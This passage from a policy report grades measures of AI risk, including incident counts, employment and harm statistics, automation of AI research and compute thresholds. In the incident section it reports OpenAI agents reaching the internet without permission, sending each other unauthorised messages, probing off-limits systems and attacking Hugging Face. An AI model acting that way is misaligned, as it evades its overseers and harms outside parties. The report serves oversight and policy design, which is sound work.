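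Extending the definition to loss of control would matter much more than the 48-hour deadline also under discussion in California. OpenAI went public two days after its alert of 19 July, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference. But its staff had seen agents on the internet without permission in late May. If the law had required OpenAI to report that as a loss of control, even the existing 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack.

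A wider definition would also make the count jump. California might go from almost no reports to dozens a year from one company, even if that company's agents behaved no differently. The state would need to publish counts under both definitions for a while, as with a new test or sensor.

### Protecting companies that report

Companies can fairly object that a public count punishes whoever looks hardest for problems. OpenAI's figure ended up in a lawsuit. Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR, but neither company has a comparable public total.

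Aviation had a similar problem. In 1974 an airline crew misunderstood an approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach a crew from another airline, who misunderstood the same approach six weeks later, in December, and flew into the mountain. All 92 people on board died.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

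A similar system for AI could protect a company that reports an agent's unauthorised internet access as long as the agent harmed nobody. It wouldn't have protected OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, because that attack had a victim. The law could stop prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them use anything they found by other means, so that a company couldn't gain immunity by reporting everything.

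AI incident reports would be harder to keep anonymous than aviation reports, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier AI developers. A reader who knows the industry could often guess which company a report describes.

Protected reporting alone doesn't produce a reliable count either. NASA warns that its reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. To measure that, airlines analyse flight-recorder data from ordinary flights, including those whose crews reported nothing. AI developers could do the same with their logs. OpenAI used monitoring software on a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, measuring how often agents sent each other unauthorised messages and how often they probed off-limits systems. Both became more common as training went on. If every developer published such rates,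 using the same monitoring software and an outside auditor, a company would gain nothing by leaving incidents unreported.

A regulator could also publish who first found each incident. A company that searched its logs less often would lower its count, but outsiders would find a larger share of its incidents, which would look worse.

### Grades

The table shows how each kind of count scores on the scoring sheet. The last row is for a count that doesn't exist yet. For this count, California would adopt the wider definition, publish totals every quarter and have auditors check companies' logs.

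| Count | Salience | Timeliness | Resistance to gaming | Validity | Power to show change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Company disclosures | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Searches of the public internet | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| SB 53 reports today | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
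| SB 53 reports with the proposed changes | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |

The press collections get a poor grade for validity because a change in news coverage can affect their counts more than a change in the number of incidents. They are still useful as a record of what can go wrong. Searches of the public internet do better because companies don't control the evidence, though the searches find only incidents that leave public traces.

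SB 53's current definition is so narrow that most years may bring no reports, and a count that stays at zero can't show a doubling. The wider definition would fix that. If OpenAI's 80 incidents happened over one year, the average would be 20 a quarter. An alarm set to go off at 28 incidents in a quarter would then give a false alarm in about 5% of quarters and catch a doubling 98% of the time. Clusters of related incidents would make it somewhat less reliable.

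## Harms that show up in public statistics

Governments already publish statistics on jobs, crimes, deaths and prices. People know the units, and many of the series go back decades. While a frontier developer can decide what to disclose about an escaped agent, AI companies have little say in how governments collect data such as monthly household surveys.

These statistics generally don't show whether AI caused a harm. Payroll records don't include a firm's reasons for not hiring, and death certificates don't show whether the person had been talking to a chatbot. To measure the harm AI does, researchers have to estimate what the numbers would have been without it. They can compare groups that AI affects more with groups it affects less, but the groups may also differ in other ways. An agency can instead count the cases in which somebody blames AI, but that count depends on what people know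 and have reason to say.

In July 2025 the OECD logged the shrinking job market for American graduates in its AI incident monitor, on the grounds that replacing entry-level workers with AI "directly leads to harm" (OECD, *AI Automation Shrinks Entry-Level Job Market for US College Graduates*, 2025). More than a year later, economists were still arguing about whether AI had caused the decline.

### How the Stanford study measures the gap

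The best-known attempt to compare affected and unaffected workers is a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

The researchers rank occupations by how far language models could automate their tasks, and then split them into five groups. They count workers aged 22 to 25 in each group and compare the count with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2026 employment of these young workers had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have grown by 10% too:

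**Shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 19%**

The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and what it would be if it had grown like employment elsewhere, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, so a count of layoffs would not show the gap. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mostly use it as an aid.

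On the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in 11 months. Earlier versions of the study led with a figure adjusted for events at individual firms, which was 13% for July 2025. A journalist who compared the first headline figure with the latest one would report a rise of six points, but two of those points come from the change of method.

### Is it AI or remote work?

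*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers remote work as another explanation for weak junior hiring. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, and working from home spread at about the same time as AI. According to the Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026), this would hurt beginners in particular because they need more supervision than experienced staff and learn by watching colleagues, both of which are harder at a distance. Using 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries, Lambert and Schindler find that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring shrinks considerably once they account for remote work.

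The timing also counts against AI as the cause. Deming (2026) reports in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of new hires in all four countries was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have caused that drop.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have partial answers. They find a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and it falls to 15 when they control for remote work. The pattern also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. As for timing, exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, fell back to their usual position by late 2022, and kept falling for more than three years after that.

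Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap falls to nine points. It isn't obvious which figure is better. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' skills, the smaller one is closer to the truth. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, and in that case the control removes some of AI's effect.

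The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but about two points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the true gap could easily be zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial firms and differ mainly on education, health and public administration.

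The researchers call the figures descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Other evidence is mixed. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in remote-friendly occupations but no consistent harm in AI-exposed ones. In 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, the economist Jed Kolko calls the research "collectively inconclusive", which seems right.

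If an agency published the gap regularly, it could give separate figures for jobs that people can and can't do from home. If the gap widened in both groups, it would be hard to attribute to remote work alone.

The measure compares exposed workers with unexposed ones, so it can't detect a harm that affects everybody, and this problem will grow with time. If AI began to replace warehouse workers as well as junior programmers, employment in the comparison group would fall too, and the gap could narrow even as more people lost work. The agency should therefore always publish each group's employment alongside the gap.

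### The graduate unemployment rate

The unemployment rate for recent graduates is easier to understand than the Stanford gap. It was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and 42% of graduates were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually need a degree. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) takes both figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

But many things affect this rate. A New York Fed analysis described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) found that remote work helped explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates and that AI did not. Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs, which suggests that the job market is weak for beginners in general. The graduate rate could therefore fall in an economic recovery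 even if AI were closing off more entry-level jobs every month.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers presumably know why they cut jobs, so asking them seems like a simple solution. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) gives 2023 as the year of the first cuts attributed to AI.

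The *Challenger Report* figures on announced job cuts come out within days of the end of the month and get wide coverage. For November 2026, the report counts 75,321 cuts (Blumenfeld, 2026). According to Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026), employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them and market and economic conditions for 25,107.

To put the November figure in context, the table combines it with totals from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The August to October row is the total for the year minus the other months.

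| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4,570 |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 16,102 |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 2,896 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 20,992 |

A few large announcements are a more likely explanation for these swings than AI replacing workers rapidly until July, nearly stopping for three months and then starting again. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer-products companies announced more cuts that month than in any other since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The company's four-year plan therefore probably accounts for much of November's jump. As *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) notes, Challenger counts announcements, and the layoffs may come later or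 never.

Companies may also be blaming AI for job cuts they would once have blamed on restructuring. Between November 2025 and November 2026, cuts blamed on AI rose from 6,280 to 20,992, while cuts blamed on restructuring fell from 20,217 to 8,092. Their total rose only from 26,497 to 29,084. This doesn't prove relabelling, since different companies announced cuts in each year, but a reorganisation built around new software fits either category.

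Employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in job cuts. A chief executive who blames AI appears to be modernising, and investors prefer that to hearing that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people in 2021. The same executive has a reason to avoid mentioning AI to staff, unions or a legislator who wants to tax automation. Human Resources Director quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market firm Lightcast, as saying that the labour data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

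New York State requires employers to warn it before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if automation or new technology contributed. By early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, although Challenger was attributing thousands of job cuts a month to AI nationally. Companies can attribute layoffs to technology in a press release or on the form, but on the form a false answer could bring legal trouble and a true one could bring unwelcome attention from the state.

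US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter. It would also cover positions that companies left unfilled because of AI, which matters more if the Stanford finding about hiring is right. But the bill would rely on employers' own explanations. A law would be harder to game if it required companies to report facts that an auditor could check against payroll, such as how many people under 26 they hired into each occupation, and left statisticians to work out the cause.

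### Workers' fears

In a Gallup poll, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

Anyone can understand this figure, and no company can game it easily, but it measures fear rather than harm. Fear rose during a year in which announced job cuts were running 41% below the year before and the unemployment rate stayed near 4%. Workers may have noticed something that doesn't show up in the totals, such as a friend's child who can't find a first job, or they may have read a lot of headlines about AI layoffs. The question also covers technology in general, not only AI. The figure is most useful for showing whether other indicators are reaching the public.

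### Reports of AI-generated abuse imagery

In the United States, technology companies must report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes cases to the police. The law doesn't require them to look for it. NCMEC received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

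Most of the million reports came from Amazon, which found abuse images when it scanned data it had collected for training AI models. The discovery is serious, but AI had not made those images. NCMEC's category includes any report connected to AI, whether somebody generated an image, uploaded an old one to a chatbot or gathered it by accident from the web, so one company's decision to search was enough to multiply the total.

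Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, look at each item and judge whether AI produced it. They confirmed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. They may have searched harder in the second year, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 260 times. The problem has almost certainly grown very fast, and the charity's count is better evidence of that than NCMEC's much larger one.

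Both organisations publish mainly annual totals, so an image reported in January may not appear in a full-year figure until more than a year later. NCMEC could make its figures more useful with fairly little effort by separating newly generated images from old ones and showing how many reports came from the largest source.

### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints from the public and publishes the previous year's totals each spring. Its report for 2025 was the first to count complaints that mentioned AI. There were about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million, roughly 4% of all reported losses.

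Counts of fraud complaints are hard for AI developers to game because the victims who file them have no reason to help or harm an AI company. But victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. Someone who sends money after a call from a cloned voice may still believe the caller was a real person, and nobody can tell from a fluent email whether software wrote it. As imitations improve, fewer victims will recognise them, so AI-related complaints could fall even as AI-related fraud rises.

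Victims may not know that AI was used against them, which lowers the FBI's count, but publicity raises it because people who have heard of voice cloning are more likely to mention it. The first year's figure can't show a trend, and part of any jump in the second year will probably come from people learning that the category exists. To find cases that victims don't recognize, the FBI could have investigators check a random sample for signs of AI, much as auditors check samples of hospital records for errors.

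### Deaths linked to chatbots

No public agency counts deaths in which a chatbot played a part, so the public has to rely on lawsuits and news stories. A mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death that April. On one day in November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides.

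A chart of lawsuits would show a jump that month because the lawyers chose to file then, though the deaths had happened at different times. Families also need to find the conversations before they can sue, and a settlement can keep the evidence out of public view.

Suicides are especially hard to attribute to chatbots because so many people use them. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Suppose a third of them had used a chatbot in their last month, about the same share as everyone else. Then more than 16,000 suicides a year would follow recent chatbot use even if chatbots had no effect. Some conversations disclosed in court are disturbing enough to be persuasive individually, but counting such cases can't show how many people would otherwise have lived, or how many a chatbot persuaded to get help.

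The CDC runs a system that collects the circumstances of violent deaths, including suicides, from police and coroners. It could add a question about chatbot conversations. The answers would take around two years to come out, and would still need comparing with chatbot use among similar people who didn't die. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots respond unsafely to people in distress, and that rate is more promising as a faster signal than any count of deaths.

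### Electricity bills

Household electricity prices are the most familiar statistic linked to AI, and they helped make data centres an election issue. The best evidence that data centres affect these prices comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which power plants compete for payments to be available when demand peaks. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt a day to about $270 for the year that began in June 2025.

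PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the auction without data centres' existing and forecast demand, and on that basis attributed $9.3 billion, or 63% of the auction's cost, to data centres. That is about $139 for the year for each of the roughly 67 million people in the region, but businesses pay a large part of it. After the higher price took effect, household bills rose by up to about 20% in some areas, though data centres were not the only cause.

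Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that American states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. Much of a bill pays for wires and poles, which cost about the same however much power flows through them, so a large new customer can reduce everybody else's share.

The two findings are compatible. Extra demand spreads the fixed costs while there is spare power, but pushes prices up once there isn't. The second study ended before PJM's higher prices reached customers. Fuel costs, storm damage and replacing old equipment would also raise bills without data centres. The monitor's method has a weakness, because it removes the data centres but leaves the supply of power plants unchanged. Without the expected demand, owners might have closed more old plants, which would have kept prices higher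 than the monitor's calculation implies.

An official series could repeat the monitor's calculation after every auction. It would give households accurate information about what data centres cost them, including data centres that mostly store photographs or stream films. Like a count of data centres, it would be a poor guide to how dangerous AI systems are.

### Harm that has not happened yet

None of these statistics changed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because nobody died or lost a job and household bills stayed the same. An agent that learned to disable its monitoring, or a model that could help someone make a weapon, wouldn't affect them either until somebody got hurt.

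These statistics could also improve over a few years in which AI systems became much harder to control, because better safeguards might reduce fraud and abuse imagery.

### Grades

Each grade in the table reflects how well a measure shows the harm in its row. A good grade for electricity costs, for example, doesn't mean they indicate loss of control.

| Measure | Salience | Timeliness | Resistance to gaming | Validity | Power to show change |
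|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap for young workers | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Graduate unemployment rate | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Workers' fear of obsolescence | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| NCMEC's AI-related reports | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Internet Watch Foundation's confirmed videos | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
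| AI-related fraud complaints | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Lawsuits over chatbot deaths | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Data centres' share of PJM's auction costs | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |

The employment gap gets a good grade for timeliness because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the series monthly between papers. It also gets a good grade for being hard to game, because thousands of employers would have to change whom they hire to move it. But it depends on a private company continuing to share its payroll data, so a government that wanted to rely on it would need the same information from its own tax or unemployment-insurance records.

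## Automation of AI research and growth of computing power

*AI research automation*, the share of AI development work done by AI systems, could give a much earlier warning than statistics on harm. If AI systems help build better ones, which then help even more, progress could become so fast that other indicators are out of date by the time they are published. A quarterly incident count is useful when new models come out every few months, but much less useful if they come out every week.

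CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces the idea of AI improving itself in a loop to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Observers now disagree about whether researchers' use of AI tools is the start of such a loop or something more ordinary. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research.

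Automation also affects how well people can supervise the research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems could produce more code and experiments than people have time to check, while companies employ fewer people who understand the details. Automation could also make supervision easier, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help with the checking.

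The automation of AI research is unlikely to produce a focusing event that draws the attention of voters and regulators. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that it will happen without a single recognisable moment and almost entirely out of public view.

### What California would measure

California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*. The Governor of California describes this as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input. No system may be able to do this yet. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system designs its own successor or sets its own research agenda. A useful measure therefore has to show the partial automation that comes before recursive self-improvement.

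Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a proposal that would require companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AIs doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin mentions no fixed limit, so the state could impose a cap, but nothing would trigger one automatically yet.

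Computing power is a sensible thing to measure because companies pay for it and already keep records of its use, but deciding what to count is difficult. Suppose an agent uses one unit of computing power to design an experiment that uses 50. The company could report one unit or 51. If a researcher approved the experiment with a click, the company might say that a person ran it and report none. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabelling their work.

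The share of computing power used for automated research can also fall while the amount grows. A company that uses 10 of its 100 units for automated research reports 10%. If it doubles its total to serve more customers and raises automated research to 18 units, it reports 9%. The state would therefore need the amount as well as the share. CalMatters describes the disclosure rule as covering the amount of computing power.

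The cap has opponents as well as technical problems. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. But it warns against rules that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since researchers have long worked this way. The proposed share could not distinguish a closely supervised agent from one that nobody checks.

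The cap may also come late or not at all. According to Wiblin, Governor-elect Becerra left it out when he listed the recommendations he welcomed. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

### The shares that companies publish

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's models rated how much Claude had contributed, so the figure could rise because Claude did more or because a newer Claude model gave the same contribution a higher rating. To tell these apart, Anthropic could have each new model re-rate an old batch of work, and have outsiders check a random sample.

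The share of code written by AI is easier to explain. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Chan and colleagues cite 50% for new code at Google. Each company measured its own share and can raise it just by letting AI write longer programs.

People can write more code than before even when AI writes most of it. Outlook Business also reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An AI share of "more than 80%" is too imprecise to show whether people were writing more or less. If the share was 80%, the code people wrote themselves was 1.6 times their whole output before 2025, but if it was 95%, they wrote less than half as much as before.

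OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a percentage. In September it said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI wrote the definition and decided when its system met it, so it could reach such a milestone sooner by choosing tasks with clearer instructions. A milestone also happens only once and doesn't show how widely a company uses the system. OpenAI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, which reached 46% in October, is more informative because OpenAI can measure it again.

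As with capability scores, whether a company wants a high or low figure depends on how the figure will be used. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, so a high figure might have impressed investors, but a cap in California would give it a reason to report a low one.

### How much faster is progress?

None of these shares shows whether AI is improving faster. In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, although Claude was writing most of its code. thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

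METR's estimate in November was higher. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic had given the nonprofit about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and METR held about 15 interviews with staff.

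The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

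The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch and METR could both be right, since Epoch couldn't test the models Anthropic had not publicly released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. A small change in either estimate could change whether a company is judged to have crossed a threshold for progress due to AI.

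Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Shortly before METR's report, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to *Iron Makes Iron*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic already has.

METR gives two reasons to doubt the doubling. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some sceptics point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about training compute only partly addresses this objection, because companies also need computing power to run experiments and agents.

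Outsiders can't settle this from the published report because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that companies have given it free use of their models.

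### Why share and speed can diverge

Speeding up one part of a project has a limited effect if the rest takes as long as before. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this:

**Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)**

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part goes. Suppose writing code used to take 30% of a research project's time. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the whole project would go only about 1.4 times as fast. The share of code written by AI would be 100%, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

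The formula also helps explain a surprising number in METR's report. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If AI made them 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and did nothing for the other 45%, the company would work about twice as fast overall. This calculation doesn't show that the staff were right, and METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey to judge risk, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

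AI can also speed up research without leading much of it. METR heard that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assistance, with people still in charge. A researcher who gets help with every experiment may finish far more of them, but an index of work "led" by AI could exclude all of that work. A cap on autonomous research would also fail to cover this acceleration, and extending the cap to assistance would restrict nearly everything the company's researchers do.

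Automation of AI research can rise without speeding up progress if each improvement takes more work than the last. A company that does twice as much research on problems that have become twice as hard will progress at the same pace as before.

### Common metrics and outside access

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no systematic reporting by leading AI companies on how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. If only one company publishes such figures, it may help its competitors and attract regulators' attention. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that the industry agree on standard measures, with help from government if necessary.

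Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, meant to be read together. Some of the easiest for a company to collect are the number of researchers, the division of computing power and the *capital share*, which is the fraction of the research budget spent on things like computers instead of people. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive. Headcount and records of how researchers spend their time would help to distinguish these explanations. Other metrics cover supervision, such as how often a company uses AI for high-stakes decisions and how often AI's mistakes get past human reviewers. A regulator would have good reason to worry if both rose together.

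The proposals differ on who should see the results. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the more sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. IFP prefers public disclosure in most cases, but it would keep the publication of automation metrics voluntary and limit legal requirements mainly to risk management and incidents. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, though they could hide one company moving much faster than the rest.

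IFP also wants government staff to work inside AI companies. According to Wiblin, California's plan would instead give state-licensed evaluators full access to the people and information they need, and the state would see their unredacted findings. The public might learn no more than it did from METR's report, but a body with the power to act would have seen the evidence.

### Power and chip sales

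Computing power leaves physical traces that outsiders can measure without a company's permission. Epoch AI estimates the electrical power of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much power it can use. Permits for backup generators provide a check on this estimate.

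An analyst can then convert power into a rough number of chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a site with 1,000 megawatts could run about 700,000 of them. Newer chips may need more power but do more calculations with it, so the analyst also has to know which kind the site uses.

Data center construction gives early warning of growth in computing power because it often takes a year or more, and a huge building is hard to hide. But satellite images can't show what the chips are doing, so a company could move half of them from serving customers to automated research overnight without any visible change. Developers also rent computing power from cloud companies, so analysts may know how large a site is without knowing who uses it.

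Chip sales give a broader total. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter, and auditors check its annual accounts. The figure omits the chips that Google designs for itself and includes sales to many customers who will never train a frontier model. It can also rise if Nvidia raises its prices.

### The legal threshold of 10^26 operations

California's SB 53 covers AI models trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A chip of the kind Nvidia introduced in 2022 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach the threshold. The 700,000 chips in the earlier example would take about four days.

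The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Otherwise, a developer could stop the original training just below the limit and call everything after it a modification.

Developers can still stay below the threshold legally. A company can find more efficient training methods, or train a small model on the answers of a competitor's larger one to gain some of its ability with much less computation. It can also let a model compute for longer when it answers, which doesn't count as training. Or it can stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations, although a model just below the threshold is unlikely to be much safer than one just above it.

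In SB 53 (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature acknowledges part of this problem, saying that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. But an analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition and raised the revenue a company needs to count as a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million.

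The threshold works better as a filter than as an indicator. ZDNet Korea's *"무산된 SB 1047, 부활하나"…캘리포니아, AI 외부 규제안 다시 꺼냈다* reports that the 2025 California report took the same view, because training compute doesn't reflect a model's actual risk or its effects on society. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025. Once every leading model exceeds the threshold, it no longer helps distinguish between them.

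### Why outsiders can't estimate the newest models

For an older language model, anyone can estimate training compute with a simple rule:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens**

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3, its 2020 model, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Those figures imply that training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/320 of California's threshold.

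Developers of the leading closed models now seldom publish either number. The rule also leaves out much of the work that goes into a recent model, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model may produce huge amounts of text. Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, but companies rarely disclose those figures either. METR saw Anthropic's figures on training compute, but the public didn't. California could require companies to report their total training compute to the state, even if it kept the details confidential.

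### Grades

The grade for the share of computing power assumes that California adopts the proposal, requires a clear definition and lets auditors check company logs.

| Measure | Salience | Timeliness | Resistance to gaming | Validity | Power to show change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research led by Claude | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Share of code written by AI | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
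| OpenAI's research intern | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Staff surveys of productivity | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Speed of progress, as measured by METR | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Share of computing power used for automated research | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Data-centre power | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Chip sales | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
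| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The share of code gets a poor grade for power because a figure already above 80% can't double. METR's measure also does badly on power, because estimating a growth rate takes many months of test scores. A sudden acceleration would barely affect the next estimate.

The share of computing power is the best candidate for a trigger if the state also collects the amount and sets the limit in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials reconsider their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. By Anthropic's own ratings, the company was already halfway there in August, so a state that starts measuring only in 2028 may never see the figure below the limit.

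## Forecasts, markets and safety ratings as indicators

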